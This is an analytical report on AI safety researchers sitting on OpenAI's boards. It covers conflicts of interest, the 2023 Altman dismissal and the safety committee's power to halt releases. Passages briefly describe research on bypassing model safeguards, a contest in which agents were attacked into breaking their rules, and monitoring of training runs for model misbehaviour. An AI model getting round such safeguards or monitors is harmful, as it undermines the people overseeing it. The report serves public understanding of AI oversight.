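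It is also hard to find a fair comparison from before Christiano joined OpenAI's board. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, but without the one-year limit of his recent estimates. He then joined the US government, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion had the impression that he largely stopped writing on the forum around that time. He has been more prominent since joining the board than he was as an official, though much of the increase may be because AI has advanced so quickly.

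Even his opening statement may have been milder than it would have been without the board seat. In a note discussed on LessWrong, he said he had softened his writing, and one commenter attributed this to his being a director. Another found the statement unusually stark for him, and suggested that the growing danger had hardened his tone more than the board seat had softened it. If so, someone who compared only his old and new writing would wrongly conclude that the seat had no effect.

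Kolter has continued to publish research that embarrasses AI developers. After his team published its method for bypassing safeguards in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that there was no obvious solution. A year after joining OpenAI's board, he co-authored *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025), which reported on a public contest to attack 22 AI agents. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts and got agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times. He has said far less about OpenAI's own conduct, and does not discuss his committee's decisions. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the 2026 break-ins, and that OpenAI did not respond.

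Toner went further than either of them while she was a director. She co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman objected. She made her most damaging accusations, that he had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it, only after she had left. Confidentiality and loyalty may have kept her from making them earlier, but the dispute over his dismissal also gave her a new reason to speak.

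### Interpreting silence

Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to know what a researcher's silence means. For example, when Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before he joined the board, he signed its standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He confirmed this in the LessWrong discussion in September 2026 and said he had not addressed it publicly before. He also said he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and has none now, so the company could not have threatened to cancel it during those years.

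Nobody has produced evidence that the agreement affected his work. But until May 2024, when OpenAI said it would not enforce such terms, people lacked a fact they needed to interpret his silence about the company. By then he was evaluating AI models for the government, so the public had an interest in knowing about the agreement.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a researcher's silence can reassure an outsider. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's safety practices are bad. A well-informed independent researcher would criticise the company 80% of the time if its practices were bad and 10% of the time if they were good. If the researcher says nothing, the outsider's estimate falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

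Now suppose the researcher is a director and would criticise the company publicly only 10% of the time if its practices were bad and 2% of the time if they were good. After the director's silence, the chance of bad practices is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.98), or about 48%, so an outsider has learned almost nothing from it. The company gains undeserved credibility if people treat the director's silence like an independent researcher's and conclude that the chance of bad practices is 18%.

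People who understand a director's position can avoid this mistake, so a researcher has good reason to say at the start which subjects will be off limits. But those people still lose the researcher as a source of information on those subjects. One LessWrong commenter often wondered what Christiano thought about new developments and could not name a good substitute.

### What management shows the board

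Executives can mislead directors without telling them anything false. Suppose they report, accurately, that a model resisted 99% of attacks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who can try 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Most directors of large companies aren't trained to ask how many attempts an attacker gets. Kolter would be hard to mislead this way because he has spent years studying the problem.

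This is an argument for giving safety seats to technical experts, but expertise helps only with results that reach the board. Toner complained about things the board did not hear about at all. If a company withheld its worst results, an expert's presence could make matters worse, because outsiders would assume that someone competent had checked them. Only comparing the company's internal records with its board papers could rule out such withholding, and a court or regulator would be more likely than a journalist to obtain both.

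### Colleagues and pay

A director can also come to sincerely share the company's point of view. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which people's judgements shifted towards the interests of a party they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they were saying. Testing a director's honesty would therefore not reveal the same bias.

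Friendship as well as money may affect a director's independence. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, studied the boards of large American companies. By the usual standard, based on financial and family ties, 87% were independent. When Hwang and Kim also counted social ties to the chief executive, only 62% were. These boards paid chief executives less, and their decisions to replace chief executives depended more on performance. Hwang and Kim could not assign directors to boards at random, so other differences between the companies may explain part of this.

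Christiano has no equity in OpenAI, which removes an obvious source of bias, but he led its alignment research for four years and has old colleagues there. He may find it easier to get a frank answer from an engineer he has known since 2018, and harder to believe that engineer's team is being reckless. A useful check would be to compare his judgements with those of a similar expert who had seen the same evidence but had no history with the company, though OpenAI would have to give that expert access.

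### Kolter and Gray Swan

Kolter has a business interest in AI safety as well as an academic one. He co-founded Gray Swan with Matt Fredrikson, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon, and Andy Zou, then a doctoral student. All three had worked on the 2023 method for bypassing safeguards. Gray Swan tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks, so companies like OpenAI are natural customers.

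OpenAI, whose safety Kolter oversees, has worked with the startup Gray Swan. When OpenAI released a model called o3-mini in January 2025, about five months after Kolter joined the board, its safety report described a collaboration with Gray Swan to measure how often users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has also published results from Gray Swan's tests.

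This could bias him in more than one direction. If Gray Swan wants more work from OpenAI, Kolter has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. If his committee relies on a Gray Swan test to decide whether a model is ready, he is judging his own company's work. But Gray Swan also benefits when developers decide they need more testing, so his financial interest may encourage him to demand stricter safety checks. That would not make him more deferential to OpenAI, though it would still be a conflict of interest if Gray Swan sold the checks.

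When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment, it mentioned his role at Gray Swan but not any recusal. He may handle the conflict privately by leaving the room, as directors often do. Outsiders do not know how much OpenAI has paid Gray Swan, how large Kolter's stake is, or whether he takes part when the committee considers Gray Swan's results. OpenAI could answer those questions without revealing anything about an unreleased model. The answers would matter more for Kolter than for an ordinary member because he chairs the committee and has special rights to information.

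### What government testing loses

OpenAI has been more open about Christiano's conflict. When it announced his appointment, it disclosed his recusal at CAISI, the government centre he still advises. The recusal excludes him from all model evaluations, including those of competitors' models, although Begeek described it as covering OpenAI matters and evaluations of OpenAI's own models. The broader exclusion makes sense because an OpenAI director who examined an unreleased Anthropic model would learn a rival's secrets, and Anthropic might hesitate to hand the model over.

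The government also loses more under the stricter terms, because few people have both led alignment research at a leading developer and evaluated other developers' models for a government. Christiano has more power in his new position because the SSC can halt a release, but that power covers only OpenAI's models.

In April 2024 he made the opposite move, leaving Anthropic's trust to work for the government. A complete break leaves less room for suspicion than a recusal does. Despite his recusal, he can presumably still advise on how developers in general should test their models or report incidents. A standard that names no company can still suit OpenAI better than its competitors, and it is unclear from the short note about his recusal whether "OpenAI-related matters" would include one. Begeek predicted that the recusal would not end suspicion about the industry's influence on the rules,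 and that suspicion would be hardest to dispel for general standards. Influence over such standards is close to the agenda-setting that worried most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. CAISI could reduce the problem by publishing a list of the subjects on which he still advises.

### Whether friends hold back

Christiano's appointment started an argument, which suggests that researchers were not reluctant to criticise a respected colleague. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, announced a resignation from Constellation, an AI safety research centre that Christiano belongs to. The commenter argued that AI companies had captured the field, that its members could not improve matters unless they were willing to speak plainly about those companies, and that Christiano had committed himself not to do so by joining OpenAI. The commenter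 decided to leave because they considered him the biggest influence on Constellation's strategy.

Others defended Christiano. One commenter thought it unethical to do technical work for OpenAI but considered a board seat defensible, and trusted him to resign and explain why if the role proved useless. After another reader raised the exit agreement, the commenter began to doubt that Christiano would speak out, but then found his explanation reasonable. Because people trusted him, Christiano probably received more patience than a stranger would have, but they still asked him awkward questions in public, and he answered some of them.

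Another commenter suggested a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up much of their public voice while others stay independent. This is sensible if the independent group stays large and willing to criticise its friends. It works less well if the best-known people all take seats, or if those outside hope to be offered one. Future appointments will therefore matter more than this one. The thread is weak evidence about them because people who feel unable to criticise a friend seldom post to say so.

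Wilkins, writing in Futurism, accused Christiano of inconsistency, asking why he was not spending every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls" if he truly believed that AI might wipe out humanity. Christiano answers that OpenAI could reduce the danger if it chose to, and that if the company disappeared, its competitors would still be building the same technology. Wilkins is right, however, that the public finds it confusing for someone with these fears to be an OpenAI director. Some people will hear that a director expects disaster and conclude that he cannot mean it, which would make his warnings less effective than those of someone with no connection to the company.

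### How independent are researchers outside?

Many professors depend on company money too, although critics often compare a researcher on a board with an independent professor. More than half of the professors whose funding the Abdallas could establish had taken money from large technology companies. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for alignment research. A professor who receives such a grant may worry about getting the next one, and has no vote on a launch and no right to see test results. Researchers without company money may still need early access to a model, which the developer can refuse.

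This weakens the case against safety seats but doesn't refute it. A professor with a grant can usually publish a critical finding at the risk of losing money, whereas a director who published the same finding from board papers could be breaking a legal duty. The director's conflict of interest is at least easy to see. Anyone who hears Christiano discuss OpenAI can find out that he sits on its board, while readers of an academic paper may not know who paid for its author's computing power two years earlier.

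## What did OpenAI's 2023 board crisis show about researcher directors' power?

On 17 November 2023, Toner and McCauley joined two other directors in dismissing Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, which no outside researcher could have done. Five days later, Altman had his job back, and Toner and McCauley were off the board. The directors explained very little at the time, and much of what the public now knows comes from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and from sworn testimony in 2025 and 2026.

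### Six directors and four votes

Formally, the nonprofit's directors had more control over OpenAI than most boards have over a company. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes how the nonprofit wholly owned a company that controlled the for-profit business. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a minority economic interest and no seat on the board. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors for dismissing a chief executive they liked, because a nonprofit has no owners and this one's board chose its own members. The for-profit's operating agreement also required it to put the charitable mission above everything else, as Not For Private Gain noted in arguing to keep that duty.

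The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. None of these three held equity in OpenAI. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without notice or a formal meeting, so removing Altman took four votes, which came from Sutskever and the three outsiders.

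Each of those votes was necessary. If an ally of Altman had held Toner's or McCauley's seat, the board would have split three to three and he would have stayed. Both women therefore influenced the dismissal.

The four directors who removed Altman would have been one vote short at the start of 2023, when the board had nine members. Three directors then left within months of each other: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

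The remaining directors had not filled the vacancies because they could not agree on whom to appoint, according to *New York Times* reporting that the programmer Simon Willison summarised in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. According to the same reporting, researchers who went on to found Anthropic had earlier asked the board to push Altman out, and left after they failed. Their complaint was much the same as Sutskever's, but they lacked the votes to remove Altman.

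### Why the decision lasted five days

OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. The directors gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

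By 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in Altman's dismissal.

Microsoft made the threat believable. On the same day, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and the letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. People who resign in protest normally lose their colleagues and the means to do their work, but these employees could have kept both by moving to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. Their departure would have left the board in control of a company with almost no staff.

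Zilis, who had left the board by then, testified that the crisis changed her view of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. She recalled Nadella describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs even though it had no vote on the board.

Investors also wanted Altman back, and many employees had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have let employees sell some of their shares. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. But money does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever testified that on the day after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing his own equity. Murati, who had given Sutskever much of his evidence against Altman, also wanted Altman to return, and testified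 that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

At a meeting that week, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The staff letter quoted a version of this remark, and Sutskever confirmed the exchange under oath, adding that he thought she had put it even more directly. Her answer was defensible as an account of a charity's duties, because the nonprofit existed to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and a company could be so badly run that humanity would be better off without it. Sutskever accepted that such circumstances could exist, but said OpenAI was nowhere near them. Employees deciding whether to stay must have heard the remark as indifference to their work.

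The board also struggled to find anyone to run the company. While Murati held Altman's job, he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." Jurors saw the exchange, Fortune (2026) reported. After two days, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

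That weekend they also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI, but the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more open to the merger than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. Toner publicly disputed this, and the Marketing AI Institute quoted her as saying that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that he was wrong about the others' support. The institute also reported that he had identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but in the transcript he said he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or the reverse.

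Altman returned as chief executive under a deal that included some concessions to the outgoing board. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back immediately, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following July. California Insider reported Altman's testimony that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Nobody could legally compel the directors to do any of this, and they used their remaining votes to win those concessions.

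### The dispute over "Decoding Intentions"

A month before the dismissal, Toner had come close to losing her seat over an academic paper, *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper asks how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI, and most of it is not about OpenAI. It concentrates on "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it does not follow through.

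The paper distinguishes four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the outset, for instance by building facilities to test its models. It can commit to costs it must keep paying, which the paper calls installment costs. Or it can pay up front for something that may later earn the money back, such as a model that is easier to interpret. The paper's case studies apply this framework to military AI, governments' promises about democratic values, and companies that release large language models.

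The paper's case study on companies compared OpenAI's decision to publish a system card for GPT-4 with Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot, Claude. The system card described the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested for them. According to the paper, researchers thought well of the card, but it did less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That launch had alarmed competitors into speeding up or sidestepping their own safety reviews. Anthropic had held Claude back until another company released something comparable, giving up possible revenue. The paper counted this as an installment cost and credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged.

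The paper compared how convincingly the two companies had signalled their intentions. It did not rank the safety of their products or tell OpenAI to copy Anthropic. It partly defended OpenAI, noting that ChatGPT ran on a model that other customers already used widely, which was presumably why the company had not seen a need for testing as detailed as GPT-4's. Still, a reader would come away thinking that Anthropic had behaved better.

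In an email first reported by the *New York Times* and described by Futurism, Altman wrote that the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. According to the *New Yorker*, he then approached other directors separately about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented other directors as supporting her removal. Toner defended the paper but later apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might read it.

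Sutskever, like Altman, disliked Helen Toner's paper. He testified that he found it strange and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He remembered that it had praised Anthropic, but not what it had criticised. He had discussed with Altman asking Toner to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Within weeks, he voted with her to remove Altman as CEO.

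The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in Willison (2023), thought the paper was a pretext for expelling Toner. He thought her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. But Altman and Brockman would have held only two of the five remaining votes, so Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have outvoted them. Altman would, however, have needed only one more director's support to win a vote on new appointments, instead of two. The emails and testimony do not prove that he used the paper as a pretext.

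Toner wrote as a scholar and, as far as anyone has shown, revealed nothing confidential. Altman had a point when he complained about her position, because people give more weight to criticism of a company when it comes from one of its directors. That weight also makes the criticism valuable to the public. A scholar joining a board could settle this beforehand by agreeing to stop writing about the company or by getting a written guarantee of the right to continue. Toner had apparently done neither, and she nearly lost her vote on who ran OpenAI over a few pages in a policy paper. A later director who knew this history would have good reason to criticise the industry rather than the company, as Christiano mostly has.

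### What management did not tell the board

Toner gave her fullest account of the dismissal on a podcast in May 2024. Fortune (2024) listed her allegations, including that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without warning the board and that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. In her deposition for the Musk case, she said she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". According to a *Business Insider* account of the same deposition, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she first heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew, so in neither account did the news come from management.

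Zilis backed her up on this point, testifying that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" about the launch and that it was the first worry about Altman she had raised inside the company. Zilis was not a neutral observer, since she is close to Musk and his lawyers called her as a witness. But she had no part in the vote to dismiss Altman and sent him a sympathetic message afterward.

Releasing ChatGPT was not obviously a decision for the board, because OpenAI intended it as a modest research preview of a model already on the market, and few people expected it to become one of the most popular products in the world. Two other allegations have more to do with safety. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later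 learned that it had approved only one. He also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Directors usually stop asking questions once they hear that a safety committee has approved something, so a false report of approval leaves the board worse off than if it had no committee.

McCauley's account matched Toner's. In a deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, she said the chief executive resisted oversight and that his behaviour led to "repeated crisis events", Piedmont Exedra reported. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

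The most persuasive support came from two executives who had backed Altman's return. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever still described a "consistent pattern of lying" when he testified. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman had told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Neither executive had an obvious reason to defend Toner and McCauley, but both had since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI.

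One of the allegations about safety now looks weaker than it did in 2023. Sutskever's memo to the outside directors accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through OpenAI's internal deployment safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether it had done so. He also realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review, because he had heard about the matter only from Murati. Musk's lawyers still put a similar accusation to their expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he had been asked to assume the facts.

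OpenAI's reply rests mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired. In March 2024, the company said the lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews, examined more than 30,000 documents and found that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It said they also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". When Toner spoke out that May, Taylor, the new chair, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter. He and Summers wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

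The review contradicts Toner less than it may seem to. In a post that Robison (2023) quoted, she had already said that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Altman's conduct could have justified dismissing him without requiring it, and the announcement did not address whether he had misled the board on particular occasions. The public cannot check the lawyers' reasoning because OpenAI did not publish a written report. Zilis testified that this bothered her more than anything else about the aftermath.

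The trial also did not settle whether Altman had been honest with his directors. In May 2026 an advisory jury found for OpenAI and the judge accepted its verdict, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The jury based its verdict on Musk having sued too late.

### Was the board powerless, or did it use its power badly?

Altman said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. Much of what happened supports him. The directors had a valid majority, no equity to protect and a legal duty to put the mission first, yet their decision lasted less than a week. They could legally choose a chief executive, but they had no way to make 770 people work for that person. McCauley had joined the board believing that OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors. The structure denied investors a vote,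 but their pressure still reached the board through the staff.

Others think the directors had enough power and wasted it. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His 52-page memo depended heavily on screenshots from Murati. He had not spoken to several of the people it named as witnesses, and said that doing so had not occurred to him. He knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing them, though the outside directors may have made inquiries without his knowledge. WilmerHale also faulted the board for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

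The directors had a reason for moving quickly and quietly. Sutskever sent his memo to the three outside directors by disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". After hearing how Altman had canvassed directors about Toner, the outside directors had reason to share that fear. But the secrecy also kept them from finding out how employees would react.

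It also left them unable to explain themselves afterwards. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account that Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #12*, the directors were counting on Murati's support but felt unable to reveal that much of their information came from her. Mowshowitz thought the reported facts would have led any responsible board to remove Altman. He also pointed out that the need to protect Murati as a source did not explain why the directors could not discuss the matter with her. Employees had only one sentence about candour, from directors most of them had probably never met. If Murati had told them that she shared the board's concerns, they would have heard those concerns from someone they knew and worked for.

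Nobody knows whether a better process would have worked. Microsoft could have made the same offer after a careful investigation, and the share sale would have been just as tempting. But the staff who signed the letter had seen no evidence, and some might have hesitated if they had read what Murati and Sutskever later said under oath. Most plausibly, the board had real power, but that power depended on cooperation it had done little to secure, especially from Murati, whose support it lost within two days.

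This weakness may matter less for other decisions, such as delaying a launch. A new chief executive needs hundreds of employees to stay, whereas a delay mainly requires them to wait. Staff and investors could still resist a long or expensive delay, but they would be unlikely to threaten to leave over a month of extra tests.

### Had Toner and McCauley been co-opted?

Board seats do not seem to have co-opted Toner and McCauley or made them loyal to Altman. Toner published criticism of OpenAI while serving on its board, and both voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive.

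The removed directors' votes to dismiss Altman are stronger evidence of their independence than their removal is. D'Angelo also voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat. Sutskever, an OpenAI executive with equity, lost his even though he had changed sides. A negotiation determined who stayed, so whether a director kept a seat does not prove whether they were independent or compliant.

OpenAI also gained credibility from the board before the crisis. In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that people should not trust any one person with this technology, and said, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." By then the directors had known for more than six months that the company had launched ChatGPT without telling them, but they had not said so publicly. Anyone reassured by Altman's answer would have wanted to know that. The directors kept their independence and had a great deal of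 influence during the five-day crisis in November, but until then their seats gave the company some credibility it had not earned.

Researcher directors had less power after the crisis. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors, whose experience was mainly in business, law and philanthropy. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried because the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley did not have "the same kind of safety experience". The board did not add an AI safety researcher until Kolter joined in August, nine months after the crisis.

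## Can OpenAI's safety committee stop a launch, and has it done so?

When Kolter joined the SSC in August 2024, it could only make recommendations. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware allow the committee to halt a release, and Kolter has testified that it has delayed models more than once, though he did not name them. The committee's role in OpenAI's decisions about its GPT-6 Astra models in autumn 2026 is much less clear.

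### From recommending to halting

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, soon after it began training its next major model. Bret Taylor chaired the committee and led it with three fellow directors, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other five members were employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment research. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations, which the full board did not have to follow. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June.

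Kolter joined the board partway through the review, about a month before OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the results on 16 September. The committee's first recommendation was to make itself independent. Taylor, Altman and the five employees left, and Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. It is unclear whether Kolter brought this about, which would have been a considerable achievement for such a new board member. Critics had objected to Altman's membership from the start, and OpenAI did not publish the committee's deliberations.

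According to the announcement, the new committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches, "including having the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". This could mean that the committee and the board could each delay a launch alone, or that they had to act together. The day before the announcement, the directors had signed a resolution setting out the committee's authority. Its text would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not released it.

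OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve the company's framework for deciding when a model is safe enough to launch. This could matter more than any single delay, because the framework affects every later model. The committee had already reviewed the test results for OpenAI's o1 model, which the company released as a preview on 12 September, three days before the directors signed the resolution. OpenAI did not disclose whether the committee had asked for changes.

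The October 2025 agreements are clearer. The California Attorney General's memorandum lets the committee insist on "mitigation measures", which can go as far as stopping a release, even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Delaware News published nearly identical terms, and Delaware's attorney general described the committee as "a critical decision maker". Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett, a Stanford Law School professor, thought the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

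California also required the company and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This is stronger than a veto because the company must wait until the members are satisfied, whereas a launch goes ahead if a committee with a veto doesn't act in time. That would explain why, by Kolter's account, merely asking for more data delayed some models. But OpenAI has not published the contract, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company has never explained which actions count as "relating to safety and security". The right might cover every release or only a few.

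The wording is also weaker on what happens before a release. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, and "mitigation measures" could include a pause in training. But halting a release is the only drastic step specified, and an AI system may do some of its most dangerous things while its developers are still testing it.

### Whether the committee can act alone

On a plain reading, the memorandum lets the committee halt a release without the consent of the full board or the company's executives. It omits the 2024 phrase "along with the full board."

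The agreements do not settle whether the full board could reverse a halt. A board can ordinarily take back powers it has delegated or change a committee's members. OpenAI would have to notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but it would not need the state's permission. The memorandum sets no minimum period for this notice, although it requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control. Replacing a member might not count as a change to the committee's authority, but Delaware's broader requirement for notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" might cover it.

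The agreements name Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but do not guarantee that he keeps the post. They also require the chair to be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board, and by September 2026 only Kolter and Christiano met that condition. To install a more compliant chair, directors would therefore have to recruit someone new or move a colleague off the company's board, and either step would be hard to hide.

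If the company released a model that the committee had halted, the Foundation could presumably sue under its contract. But the Foundation's board would decide whether to sue, and nearly all of its members are also directors of the company. California could go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which the memorandum designates for disputes. Openly defying the committee would therefore be a serious legal risk for OpenAI's executives, and they would find it much easier to persuade the committee's members that a model was ready.

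### How a launch reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, describes most of the process. It sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model that reaches the lower threshold, High, until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

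Together with the 2024 announcement and the 2025 agreements, the framework implies roughly these steps:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model, sometimes with outside firms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests that the company ran with Gray Swan, the startup Kolter co-founded.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards.
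3. OpenAI's senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations.
4. Company leaders brief the SSC on the results. The committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams.
5. The committee can ask for more information, request a delay, require further safeguards or halt the release.
6. After a launch, the committee receives reports on how the model behaves in use.

The committee reviews a model near the end of the release process, when the people briefing it may already have decided that the model is ready. They also choose which results to emphasise. Regular contact with the safety teams should help, since an engineer could tell the committee if the leadership had rejected their advice. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often that happens, or whether executives are present when it does.

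A safeguard that the committee requires could use a lot of computing power. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI began monitoring many more of its internal training runs and tests for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for this at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Executives short of computing power would notice a demand that large, and might prefer a short delay to such a safeguard.

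OpenAI's written safety framework has not kept up with the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain noted that the framework still did not mention the split between the Foundation and the company, or the committee's authority to halt a release. An employee who relied on it would think the committee merely "provides oversight" of executives' decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the document, which gives the company a chance to specify when it needs the committee's approval.

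The campaign was more worried about the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine the company up to $1 million for each violation of this framework. But the campaign says it is narrower than the older one, mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, and leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The agreements with the states give legal backing to the committee's power to halt a launch, but much of the testing that informs the committee remains voluntary.

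### Who sits on the committee and the two boards

The committee probably consists of Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI's most recent full list of members appears to date from September 2024. O'Brien counted four members in November 2025 and named Kolter and Nakasone. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were still directors in early September 2026, and on 9 September the OpenAI Foundation added Christiano to the committee and confirmed that Kolter was still its chair.

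The table shows how the committee overlaps with the two boards. It assumes that nobody has joined or left since Christiano's appointment.

| Director | OpenAI Foundation board | SSC | OpenAI Group PBC board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Votes | Chair | Observes |
| Paul Christiano | Votes | Member | Observes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Votes | Probably a member | Votes |
| Paul Nakasone | Votes | Probably a member | Votes |
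| Nicole Seligman | Votes | Probably a member | Votes |
| Sam Altman | Votes | Left in September 2024 | Votes |
| Bret Taylor, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Vote | Not known to belong | Vote |

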